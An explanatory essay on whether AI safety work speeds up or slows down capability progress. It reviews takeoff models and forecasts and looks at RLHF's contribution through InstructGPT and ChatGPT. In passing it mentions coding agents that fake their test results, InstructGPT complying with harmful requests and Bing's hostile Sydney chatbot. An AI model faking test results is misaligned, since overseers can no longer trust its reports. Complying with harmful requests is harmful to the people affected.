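# How alignment and safety work change the rate of AI capability progress

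## What is a takeoff model, and where does safety work touch it?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from helping with AI research to far exceeding human ability. Forecasters disagree about whether it will take months or many years. A takeoff model is a set of equations that forecasts this period from how much computing power (compute) AI companies have, how many people do the research, and how fast they find better algorithms. Most such models leave out the work of making AI safe. That work uses some of the same chips and people as capability research, so it could slow progress. It could also speed up progress, since an AI system that nobody can trust is of little use as a product or as a researcher.

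The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Economists have since put his argument into the equations they use for research in other industries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some input runs short. The usual name for machines designing better machines is recursive self-improvement. According to METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Forecasters need to know how strong the feedback is.

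### The research feedback loop

Compute and research labour produce better algorithms. Better algorithms get better AI out of the same chips. Better AI then does some of the research, which has much the same effect as hiring more researchers, and the loop goes round again. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa uses an equation that comes down to one line:

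growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

Here S is software efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute. L is the human research staff, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As f rises, the humans concentrate on the remaining tasks, so dividing L by 1 − f gives the laboratory's effective staff size. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The model has a feedback loop because f rises with C × S.

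*Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, gives a worked example. Each year, chips improve by about 1.5x for the same money, spending on chips grows by 2.5x, and algorithms become 3x as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by a little over 11x a year, which the report rounds down to 10x. On these figures, a company that bought no chips for a year would still triple its effective compute.

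*Uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. Suppose a project has ten equal tasks and AI does five of them almost instantly. People then finish the project in half the time, which is a 2x uplift. Making the AI faster won't raise the uplift above 2x, because the other five tasks still take as long as before. Kwa guessed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reports of 1.4x to 2x from a survey of technical workers and roughly 4x from Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview. They say that the sizes are hard to interpret but that the upward trend is clear.

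Kwa's equation weights compute more heavily than labour, so a 2x uplift, which doubles the effective staff, makes software improve only about 7% to 27% faster over the range he allows for α. AI progress does feed back into further progress, but each doubling of S cuts the growth rate of S by between 19% and 50% unless extra labour or compute makes up the loss.

Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on every link in the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each path from today's algorithms to the discovery of new ones, then add up the paths. If the total is above one, progress accelerates even with human staff and compute held fixed. Their rough calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.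 Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive, and they put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents arrived. They think this figure has been rising lately, but they stress how uncertain the inputs are. They know least about how much research a more capable model adds, and much of the argument about safety work will be about that link.

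In a wider loop, better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which are used to train better AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, builds its economic model of the AI transition around this loop. The loop is slower than the research loop, and for now investors' expectations drive it more than sales do.

Forecasters also need to measure how advanced today's systems are. Effective compute is a poor guide to what a model can do in practice, so many use the *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours finishes half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends the trend in this measure to estimate when AI could replace a laboratory's whole coding staff. The measure is a shaky basis for such a forecast.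 Kwa points out that one assumption in the model, about whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

### The internal frontier and the public frontier

The research loop runs on the models available inside a laboratory, which may be more capable than any the public can use. The most capable model inside a laboratory is the *internal frontier*, and the most capable model open to outside users is the *public frontier*. A company may use a model internally before releasing it or, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, use it internally and never release it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal use "upstream" of release, because the models that do research today help determine which public systems exist later, and when.

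Outsiders can mostly only guess how far a lab's internal models are ahead of its public ones. The software developer Simon Willison found one clue in a chart of what OpenAI's median researcher spends on coding agents, which stayed around $150 a day into July 2026 and then rose to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones by a month or more.

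The lead could grow if laboratories keep models capable of AI research internal. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer on this in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected laboratories to do so, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant described a middle course in which a company trains a large model, never sells it, and uses it to teach the cheaper models it does sell.

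*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves the term "internally deployed" for models that do privileged work such as AI research, evaluation or safety research, and calls the rest unreleased. This is the right distinction for takeoff, because a model adds to f only once researchers may use it. A month of tests therefore delays the research loop if it comes before internal use, but only delays customers if it comes before public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests, explicitly as speculation, that companies may run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than public ones. If they do, some of the delay from safety work never affects the research loop.

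### A delay and a lower growth rate

Releasing a model three months late causes a fixed delay, while the effect of a field improving 10% more slowly grows over time, though people often talk about the two as if they were the same. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. A laboratory that loses three months once is behind where it would have been by a factor of 1.8, both one year later and five years later. If the whole field improves 10% more slowly, it is behind by a factor of 1.3 after one year and 3.2 after five.

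A three-month delay pushes every milestone back three months. Slowing growth by 10% pushes a milestone back by about six weeks if it was due in a year, three months if it was due in 27 months, and more than a year if it was due in ten years. Delays are therefore a bigger concern than slower growth for anyone who expects takeoff soon, while the reverse is true for anyone who expects it in the 2040s.

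The literature on safety costs does not always distinguish delays from reductions in speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes safety testing in ordinary product research as a fixed cost or a temporary delay, but describes safety measures in the race to advanced AI as a burden that slows development. Both descriptions can be true of different measures, but a forecaster still has to decide which one to use.

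Feedback also blurs the distinction. A lower growth rate leaves less AI labour for the next round of research, so the loss compounds. After a pause, a laboratory can recover part of the lost time, because chips keep arriving while the researchers wait. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes this effect in its takeoff model, where a laboratory that pauses or slows down reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

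### What counts as safety work

Safety work is whatever people do to lower the chance that an AI system causes harm or acts against the intentions of those responsible for it. It includes alignment training, which shapes what a model tries to do; evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies; oversight, where people or other AI systems watch what a model does; safeguards such as filters against misuse; and security against theft of the model. Decisions not to train or release a system also count, even though they may involve no research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also includes forecasting AI progress. Anthropic expects in *When AI builds itself* that securing, monitoring and shaping the behaviour of AI systems will matter much more if those systems come to build their own successors.

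Some safety work is hard to distinguish from ordinary product work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives "ensuring that systems follow user instructions" as an example of safety and security research, but any product manager would want that too. An engineer who stops a coding agent from faking its test results fixes both a safety problem and a commercial one. Good security that keeps a dangerous model away from criminals also keeps trade secrets away from competitors.

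How we classify these cases can determine in advance whether safety work appears to speed up or slow down progress. If we count everything that makes a model safer, safety work looks productive because it includes improvements that a company would have made anyway to please its customers. It appears only to slow progress if we count just the work that no customer would pay for. We can avoid this problem by asking how the pace of progress would have changed if a company had done less of a particular activity, whichever department paid for it.

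### The channels

The performance, money, compute or time a developer gives up to make a system safe rather than unsafe is usually called the *alignment tax*. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures such a tax by how complicated a safety technique is to implement and how much general capability it removes, and reports only a marginal loss for its own technique. Safety research can also slow progress by diverting resources from capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that a laboratory at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5% into safety. On those numbers, abandoning safety research entirely would give the laboratory only a tenth more compute for capabilities, so this diversion has a fairly small effect unless safety budgets are much larger. Pauses are not limited in this way, and Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown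 among the possible bottlenecks to superhuman AI, but caution that economic and military competition may override it.

The same report contains the main argument for the other side. It assumes that someone will solve alignment, but acknowledges that alignment difficulties could be a "direct bottleneck" to capability, because people can't make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system in automated research. Part of the difficulty is checking the AI's work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research most where verifying results takes little effort, such as making existing software run faster, and least where it takes a lot, such as designing a new model architecture. Better oversight might widen the range of work that people can safely hand over.

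| Channel | Claimed effect on progress | How it would work | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance cost | Slows | Safety training or restrictions make a model less able | The share of research AI can do |
| Resources diverted | Slows | Staff and chips go to safety instead of capability | Research labour and compute |
| Testing time | Slows | A model waits for tests before people may use it | The date of release, or of internal use |
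| Pauses and regulation | Slows | A company or government halts or limits training or use | Potentially every input, for a time or for good |
| Usability | Speeds | A model does what people ask of it | Revenue, and the share of research AI can do |
| Reliability | Speeds | AI agents finish long tasks without cheating or breaking things | The share of research AI can do |
| Checkable AI labour | Speeds | People can confirm an AI's results quickly | How much AI research a laboratory can put to use |
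| Trust and revenue | Speeds | Customers and investors pay for systems they trust | Money for compute |

The overall record of AI progress cannot show whether the speedups or the slowdowns in the table are larger. In the studies that Cunningham and colleagues collect, estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5x to 10x a year, partly because the studies measure different things. That range would hide a 10% effect in either direction. The evidence has to come from narrower comparisons, such as the same model with and without a safety measure, or one company before and after a pause.

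## Do current takeoff forecasts include safety work?

Forecasters rarely include a separate equation for safety work. They adjust their results by hand or say they assume that nobody slows down on purpose. Their forecasts still include some of the effect of safety work because they are fitted to past progress, which happened while laboratories were aligning and testing AI models. How well this accounts for future safety work depends on whether that work continues to affect progress as much as it has so far.

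### Davidson's framework and GATE

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published his compute-centric framework in 2023. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced an online version with adjustable parameters. The framework starts with a guess at how much training compute it would take to build AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Davidson's median was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of those tasks would need 10,000 times less compute, and he defined takeoff as the time between reaching these two levels. As effective compute grows, AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, which shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5 in his simulations.

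Davidson gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 50% chance that it would last less than three years, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100. He reached these figures by adjusting his simulation results, because the model ignored some of the friction in developing and deploying AI. Safety enters the forecast through that kind of judgement, since he lists deliberate slowdown by people worried about the risks as one reason takeoff might last more than five years.

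His milestones also measure what AI could do after up to a year of work to fit it into a business, whether or not anyone allows it to do those things. He expected caution, business inertia and political resistance to delay the use of aligned AI across the economy by years. He expected less delay inside AI laboratories, which face fewer rules and have strong reasons to use the newest model.

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), has three modules. In the first, investment buys effective compute. In the second, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. In the third, automation raises economic output, which leaves more to invest in AI. None of the modules is devoted to safety, but the numbers that connect them could still include safety costs. If a company has to spend part of its budget on testing, for example, each dollar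 of investment buys less effective compute.

Both models are very sensitive to their main inputs. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for human-level AI, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. GATE's median settings give 2034. If Davidson had slowed all progress by 10% in 2023, his date would have moved by about two years, so errors in his other inputs shifted the date several times more than a moderate slowdown from safety work would have.

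### Forethought's model and the AI Futures Model

Davidson and Houlden wrote a second model in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation. It covers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI gets faster and faster at improving itself without extra chips. The AI Futures Project describes it as relying mainly on how quickly developers have learned to get the same performance more efficiently. Because the model holds compute fixed, it leaves out any effect safety work has through sales and investment. It would partly include any effect on algorithms, because laboratories were also devoting staff and chips to safety when they made their past efficiency gains.

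The AI Futures Model also covers the years before full automation. Its first stage ends with an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which also has the *research taste* of the best human researchers. Research taste here means judgement about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers, and this self-improvement either speeds up or stalls until more compute is available.

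The model estimates how much experimental work a company can get through, X, from its compute and its coding labour:

X = (w × c^ρ + (1 − w) × l^ρ)^(1/ρ), where c = C^0.65 and l = L^0.5

C is the compute available for experiments, and L is coding labour from people and AI together. The weight w sets how much each matters. Doubling C raises c by 57%, but doubling L raises l by only 41%, since extra coders get in one another's way. The estimate for ρ is about −0.155, so extra coding labour is a poor substitute for compute. The rate of software improvement depends on X and research taste, and AI's research taste improves with effective compute.

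No term in this equation stands for safety work, but the equation shows why diverting a moderate share of chips might have little effect. If safety researchers took 10% of the experiment compute, c would fall by less than 7%, and X by less than that. The loss would be larger if they also took chips from training runs or from the AI agents that write the code.

A model like this can omit a delay without anyone noticing. Until the summer of 2026, it left out the time it takes to retrain an AI system before the system can benefit from a new algorithm. Adding that time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, suspected that other steps were missing too, so he gave each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff length of six months, counted from the automated coder to AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Safety testing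 could be one of those missing steps.

### As fast as is technically feasible

The AI Futures Project's story *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) treated a slowdown as a real possibility, with both a "slowdown" and a "race" ending. The group's numerical forecasts were less clear. In August 2026 it acknowledged that it had never properly settled whether its dates allowed for slowdowns. Its supplementary notes implied that they did, but in practice the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some of them were assuming the opposite. They decided that their dates would from then on assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it, for example, because they thought this more informative than guessing how much slowdown there would be.

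Nobody can say how much slowdown the earlier medians include, so some changes in the project's dates may not be responses to new evidence about AI.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August dates for an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of November 2027 and put 80% of his probability between January 2027 and April 2030. Halstead's median was January 2029, with a range from January 2027 to January 2050. Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with a range from June 2027 to October 2070. All three use the same model, but they give it different inputs and adjust its output differently.

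They estimated the date by extending trends in time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, giving uplift the most weight. In the simplest version of the uplift extrapolation, Kokotajlo put current coding uplift at 2x, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He guessed that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027.

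In a further comparison of events with the *AI 2027* scenario, progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. The comparison includes delays from every cause, including safety work, but cannot separate them.

It is unclear what "technically feasible" means for ordinary safety work. Stopping a coding agent from faking its test results presumably counts as part of fast progress, since customers want that too. A company rule that a new model must wait a month for outside testers is not a technical limit, so a strict reading of the assumption removes that month. But the forecasters extend trends from years in which companies did wait for tests, and nobody has removed those waits from the trends. The forecast dates therefore assume about as much caution as in the recent past, and may not be the earliest feasible.

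### The November dates

The forecast dates moved much closer in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) points out that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The forecasters took METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7x. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

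They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty |
| Extend the rise in how much research uplift each benchmark point adds | July or December 2027, depending on when the speedup began |
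| Use a simple model by Davidson of an explosion driven by software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The estimates span about a year and a half. The earliest depends heavily on how recently the acceleration began. When the forecasters also required simulations to show a speedup of just 1.2x in May 2026, they got later dates, because those simulations usually have slower growth. The latest estimate ignores further acceleration from automation, which would make it earlier, but employees may also exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make it later. Most of these methods draw on Anthropic's experience, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and their forecasts reflect one company's safety practices.

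The November assumption is worded more loosely than August's. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" would allow routine testing and perhaps a short pause. The forecast also doesn't depend on anyone solving alignment. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, but still expect one in 2027. They define the milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. That requires some confidence in the AI, but the confidence could be misplaced.

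Other forecasters are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no one acts to slow development. If companies or governments do slow or pause it, he expects longer timelines.

### Is safety work already in the trend?

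Halstead raised an argument for leaving safety out of the equations when he adjusted his August forecast. He thinks it plausible that alignment and "epistemics" (roughly, how well an AI forms and handles its beliefs) will be the bottleneck for the automated coder. But shortcomings of this kind have already been reducing uplift, so a forecast that extends the uplift trend already includes them, in a sense.

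The same argument applies when safety work slows progress. Suppose a field would gain 10 points a year on some capability index without safety work, and safety work slows it by a tenth. Its recorded progress is then 9 points a year. On that trend, a milestone 27 points away is three years off, which is correct as long as safety work keeps slowing progress by a tenth. A forecaster who deducted another 10% for safety would count the same slowdown twice and put the milestone four months too late.

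Trends differ in how much they reflect the effects of safety work. Employees who estimate their own uplift should already have subtracted the hours they spent checking an agent's work. Revenue reflects customers' distrust and late releases. A benchmark score reflects any ability that a model lost in safety training, but not the time an engineer spends waiting for permission to use the model.

Benchmarks may miss much of what happens in real work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the 80% time horizon of OpenAI's systems on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He attributes this to the messiness of real work and does not single out safety. But if benchmarks leave out this messiness, they could also leave out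 the work of supervising AI.

The argument fails when safety work takes a growing share of potential progress. If the share in the earlier example starts at a tenth and rises steadily by ten percentage points a year, the field reaches the milestone in 3.8 years instead of three. By then, safety work takes nearly half of the field's potential progress. The change would be hard to spot early, because after six months the field would have gained 4.4 points instead of the 4.5 expected from the old trend.

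Halstead gives a reason to expect something like this. Alignment and narrow technical skill may be gross complements, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A laboratory gains little from agents that write code twice as fast if it doesn't trust them with more of the work. If alignment improves more slowly than skill, it will eventually become the bottleneck, and the uplift trend will bend downwards. Halstead raises this only as a possibility and doesn't quantify it.

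A delay of fixed length can matter more as other work speeds up. Suppose a laboratory takes five months to develop each model and then one month to test it before researchers may use it. If AI makes development five times as fast, the whole cycle shrinks from six months to two, so new models arrive three times as often rather than five. The test still takes one month, but it now takes up half of the cycle instead of a sixth. Data from before the speedup would show the test as a small, steady delay, but the acceleration that takeoff models forecast would make it a large part of the cycle.

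Forecasts that extrapolate past trends handle sudden pauses even less well. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the August forecast. A co-author replied that it had not, because the forecasting model is already meant to account for a more powerful system every few months. A long pause would interrupt that sequence, and a curve fitted to years without pauses doesn't account for one. Having a few pauses in the data wouldn't help much. If companies pause when a system crosses a danger threshold, pauses should become more common as systems become more capable, so their past frequency would underestimate their future frequency.

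Forecasters can refit their models as new data come in, and the AI Futures Project intends to do so regularly. Refitting would detect a gradual change over a decade, but it would help much less in a takeoff lasting a year, because most of the effect could be over before it showed up in the trend.

Progress could also be faster than the trend if safety work's overhead fell. In the example, removing the entire 10% overhead would bring the milestone forward by less than four months. Any larger gain would have to come from safety work that makes AI more useful.

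## Did RLHF make AI progress faster?

The main example of safety work that made AI more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers who wanted AI to act on human intentions developed it for language models, and OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT. Some people in AI safety think this work by their colleagues sped up AI progress. Whether it did depends on how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, and on how soon others would have done the same work.

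### How RLHF works

A language model starts with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. A model with only this training continues the text it is given, which isn't always what the user wants. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories.

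*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by about 40 contractors. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts from customers and the contractors themselves.

Next, the contractors compared answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs in which one answer is better than the other. The researchers used these pairs to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over the pairs:

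loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Here r is the score, and σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the choice the contractor made.

Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody had to read these answers, because the reward model took the contractors' place. But it only approximates what people like, and too much training against it produces answers that it overrates. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

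reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

p_new is the probability that the model in training would give this answer, and p_old is the probability for the model that had only imitated demonstrations. The penalty grows as the two models drift apart, and β sets its weight.

RLHF needs little human labour. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the technique, estimates that 5,000 human judgements took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

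### What InstructGPT gained and lost

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), like GPT-3 itself. The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full GPT-3. The researchers also compared InstructGPT with several alternatives:

| Compared with | How often the contractors preferred InstructGPT |
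|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt that shows it how to follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 after imitating demonstrations only | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less without that request, and much more when the prompt asked for toxicity. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. The researchers had told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and the resulting model did what users asked even when the request was harmful.

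The contractors who judged the models had also supplied the training data, so they might have preferred InstructGPT because it had been trained to match their own tastes. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with a separate group of contractors, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

This training took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. Fine-tuning on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. These figures exclude the contractors' pay and the failed experiments. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

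But InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. The researchers called this an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that the model kept training on next-word prediction. This shrank the declines on every test without making contractors like the answers any less. HellaSwag scores even rose above GPT-3's, but scores on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD stayed somewhat below. A heavier penalty for drifting from the imitation model worked less well, because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully reversed the declines. These results are for models from 2022, and the effect could be quite different in today's models.

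### Ability that was already there

RLHF seems mostly to have brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data was over 96% English and contained very little code. It can't have learned French or programming from so few examples. A good prompt also brought out some of the same ability in GPT-3 without any fine-tuning, which is why InstructGPT's win rate drops from 85% to 71% in the second row of the table.

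One way to measure such an improvement is by how much more pretraining would have achieved the same result. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with compute C and then improved does as well as an unimproved model trained with 5C, the gain is 5. They estimated the gain for a range of techniques that developers use after pretraining, and found that most had a gain above 5 and many above 20.

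InstructGPT's figures were far higher. For following instructions, training the model to imitate demonstrations helped more than making it 30 times larger, and reinforcement learning then helped more than making it another 130 times larger. Multiplying these gives a gain equivalent to making the model over 3,900 times larger. On three other benchmarks, two for summarising and one for avoiding common misconceptions, the small InstructGPT beat the full GPT-3, which is over 130 times larger. It showed no gain on many other language benchmarks.

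If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a gain of 130 is worth about two years of progress and a gain of 3,900 about three and a half. These figures don't show that RLHF advanced AI by that much, because the larger one measures how much people like the answers, which is what the training optimised. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain can look enormous because extra pretraining does little for the task. A bigger GPT-3 would still have continued the text instead of answering. RLHF therefore fixed a problem that scale alone fixed very slowly, but the zero gains on other benchmarks suggest that the model didn't become more capable in general.

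They also estimate that this training used only 0.31% as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI's own figures imply a share several times larger, though still small. The 0.31% estimate is based on the amount of text used in training, so it probably misses some of the compute used to generate and score answers.

### The product

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch, and its analysts couldn't recall a consumer internet app growing faster. But RLHF was only one of the changes since GPT-3. The underlying model was also better, and anyone could use ChatGPT for free through a simple chat window.

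Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argued that RLHF was not yet very important to revenue, since imitation learning worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited at least half of this to RLHF.

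Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* bring up two natural experiments. The first compares text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, with text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model and released a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Other commenters pointed out that the models' pretraining data might also have differed, in which case RLHF would explain only part of that improvement.

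The other example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was notorious for its hostile behaviour in early 2023. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If that guess was right, Habryka argued, RLHF was the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, even though they had no RLHF.

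The InstructGPT experiment is better evidence, because its models had the same pretraining. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the imitation-only model 73% of the time. That is a bigger difference than "nearly as well" suggests, but customers who had never seen InstructGPT might still have been impressed by the imitation-only model. One commenter guessed that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones. Preventing bad answers could matter more to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. If so, RLHF's commercial value came largely from making models safer to release.

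### Reasoning models

Today's *reasoning models* work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. As in RLHF, a pretrained model tries many answers, each answer is scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. For reasoning models, though, a program can often do the scoring.

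RLHF clearly led to later methods for learning from preferences. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several, including direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which only needs each answer to be labelled good or bad. But these are mostly alternative ways to do what RLHF does.

RLHF's link to reasoning is less direct. Davidson and colleagues describe how researchers in 2021 trained a *verifier* to predict whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. The main model proposed 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters did better than a model with 175 billion parameters trained only on correct solutions. In 2023, other researchers paid people to judge every step of a solution, not just the final answer, and trained a verifier on about 800,000 of these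 judgements. This raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points, which Davidson and colleagues count as an 8x gain in compute. The newer verifier combines human feedback, as in RLHF, with the kind of step-by-step mathematics that reasoning models are good at.

Other groups developed similar training methods without using human preferences. In a 2022 experiment, a language model wrote programming puzzles and tried to solve them, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the model trained on the correct ones. This improved its coding more than a 22-fold increase in pretraining compute did. Modern training on checkable problems resembles this experiment at least as much as it resembles InstructGPT.

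RLHF probably sped up AI progress by giving companies practice at running reinforcement learning on very large language models. This inference is plausible because RLHF came before reasoning models and shares training machinery with them, but nobody has shown how much longer reasoning models would have taken to arrive without it.

### How soon would others have done it?

An early invention speeds up progress only until somebody else would have made it. Suppose usable chatbots let the field progress 10% faster, and other companies would have built them a year later anyway. The field would then gain a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The gain could be somewhat larger if the extra revenue bought chips or attracted researchers who stayed.

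Christiano thought others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He pointed to John Schulman, who already worked on reinforcement learning and whose team, he believed, had built ChatGPT. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation. Habryka wanted evidence of RLHF teams at companies that Christiano and his colleagues hadn't influenced. He noted that before ChatGPT, the only laboratory besides OpenAI with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI.

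The evidence for a short lead is mixed. By 2021, groups outside OpenAI had published FLAN and T0, which were trained to follow instructions. But the contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 trained on either one's dataset. Many more groups worked on preference methods from 2023, though ChatGPT's success gave them an obvious reason to start. A lead of a year or two seems plausible, but not one of ten years.

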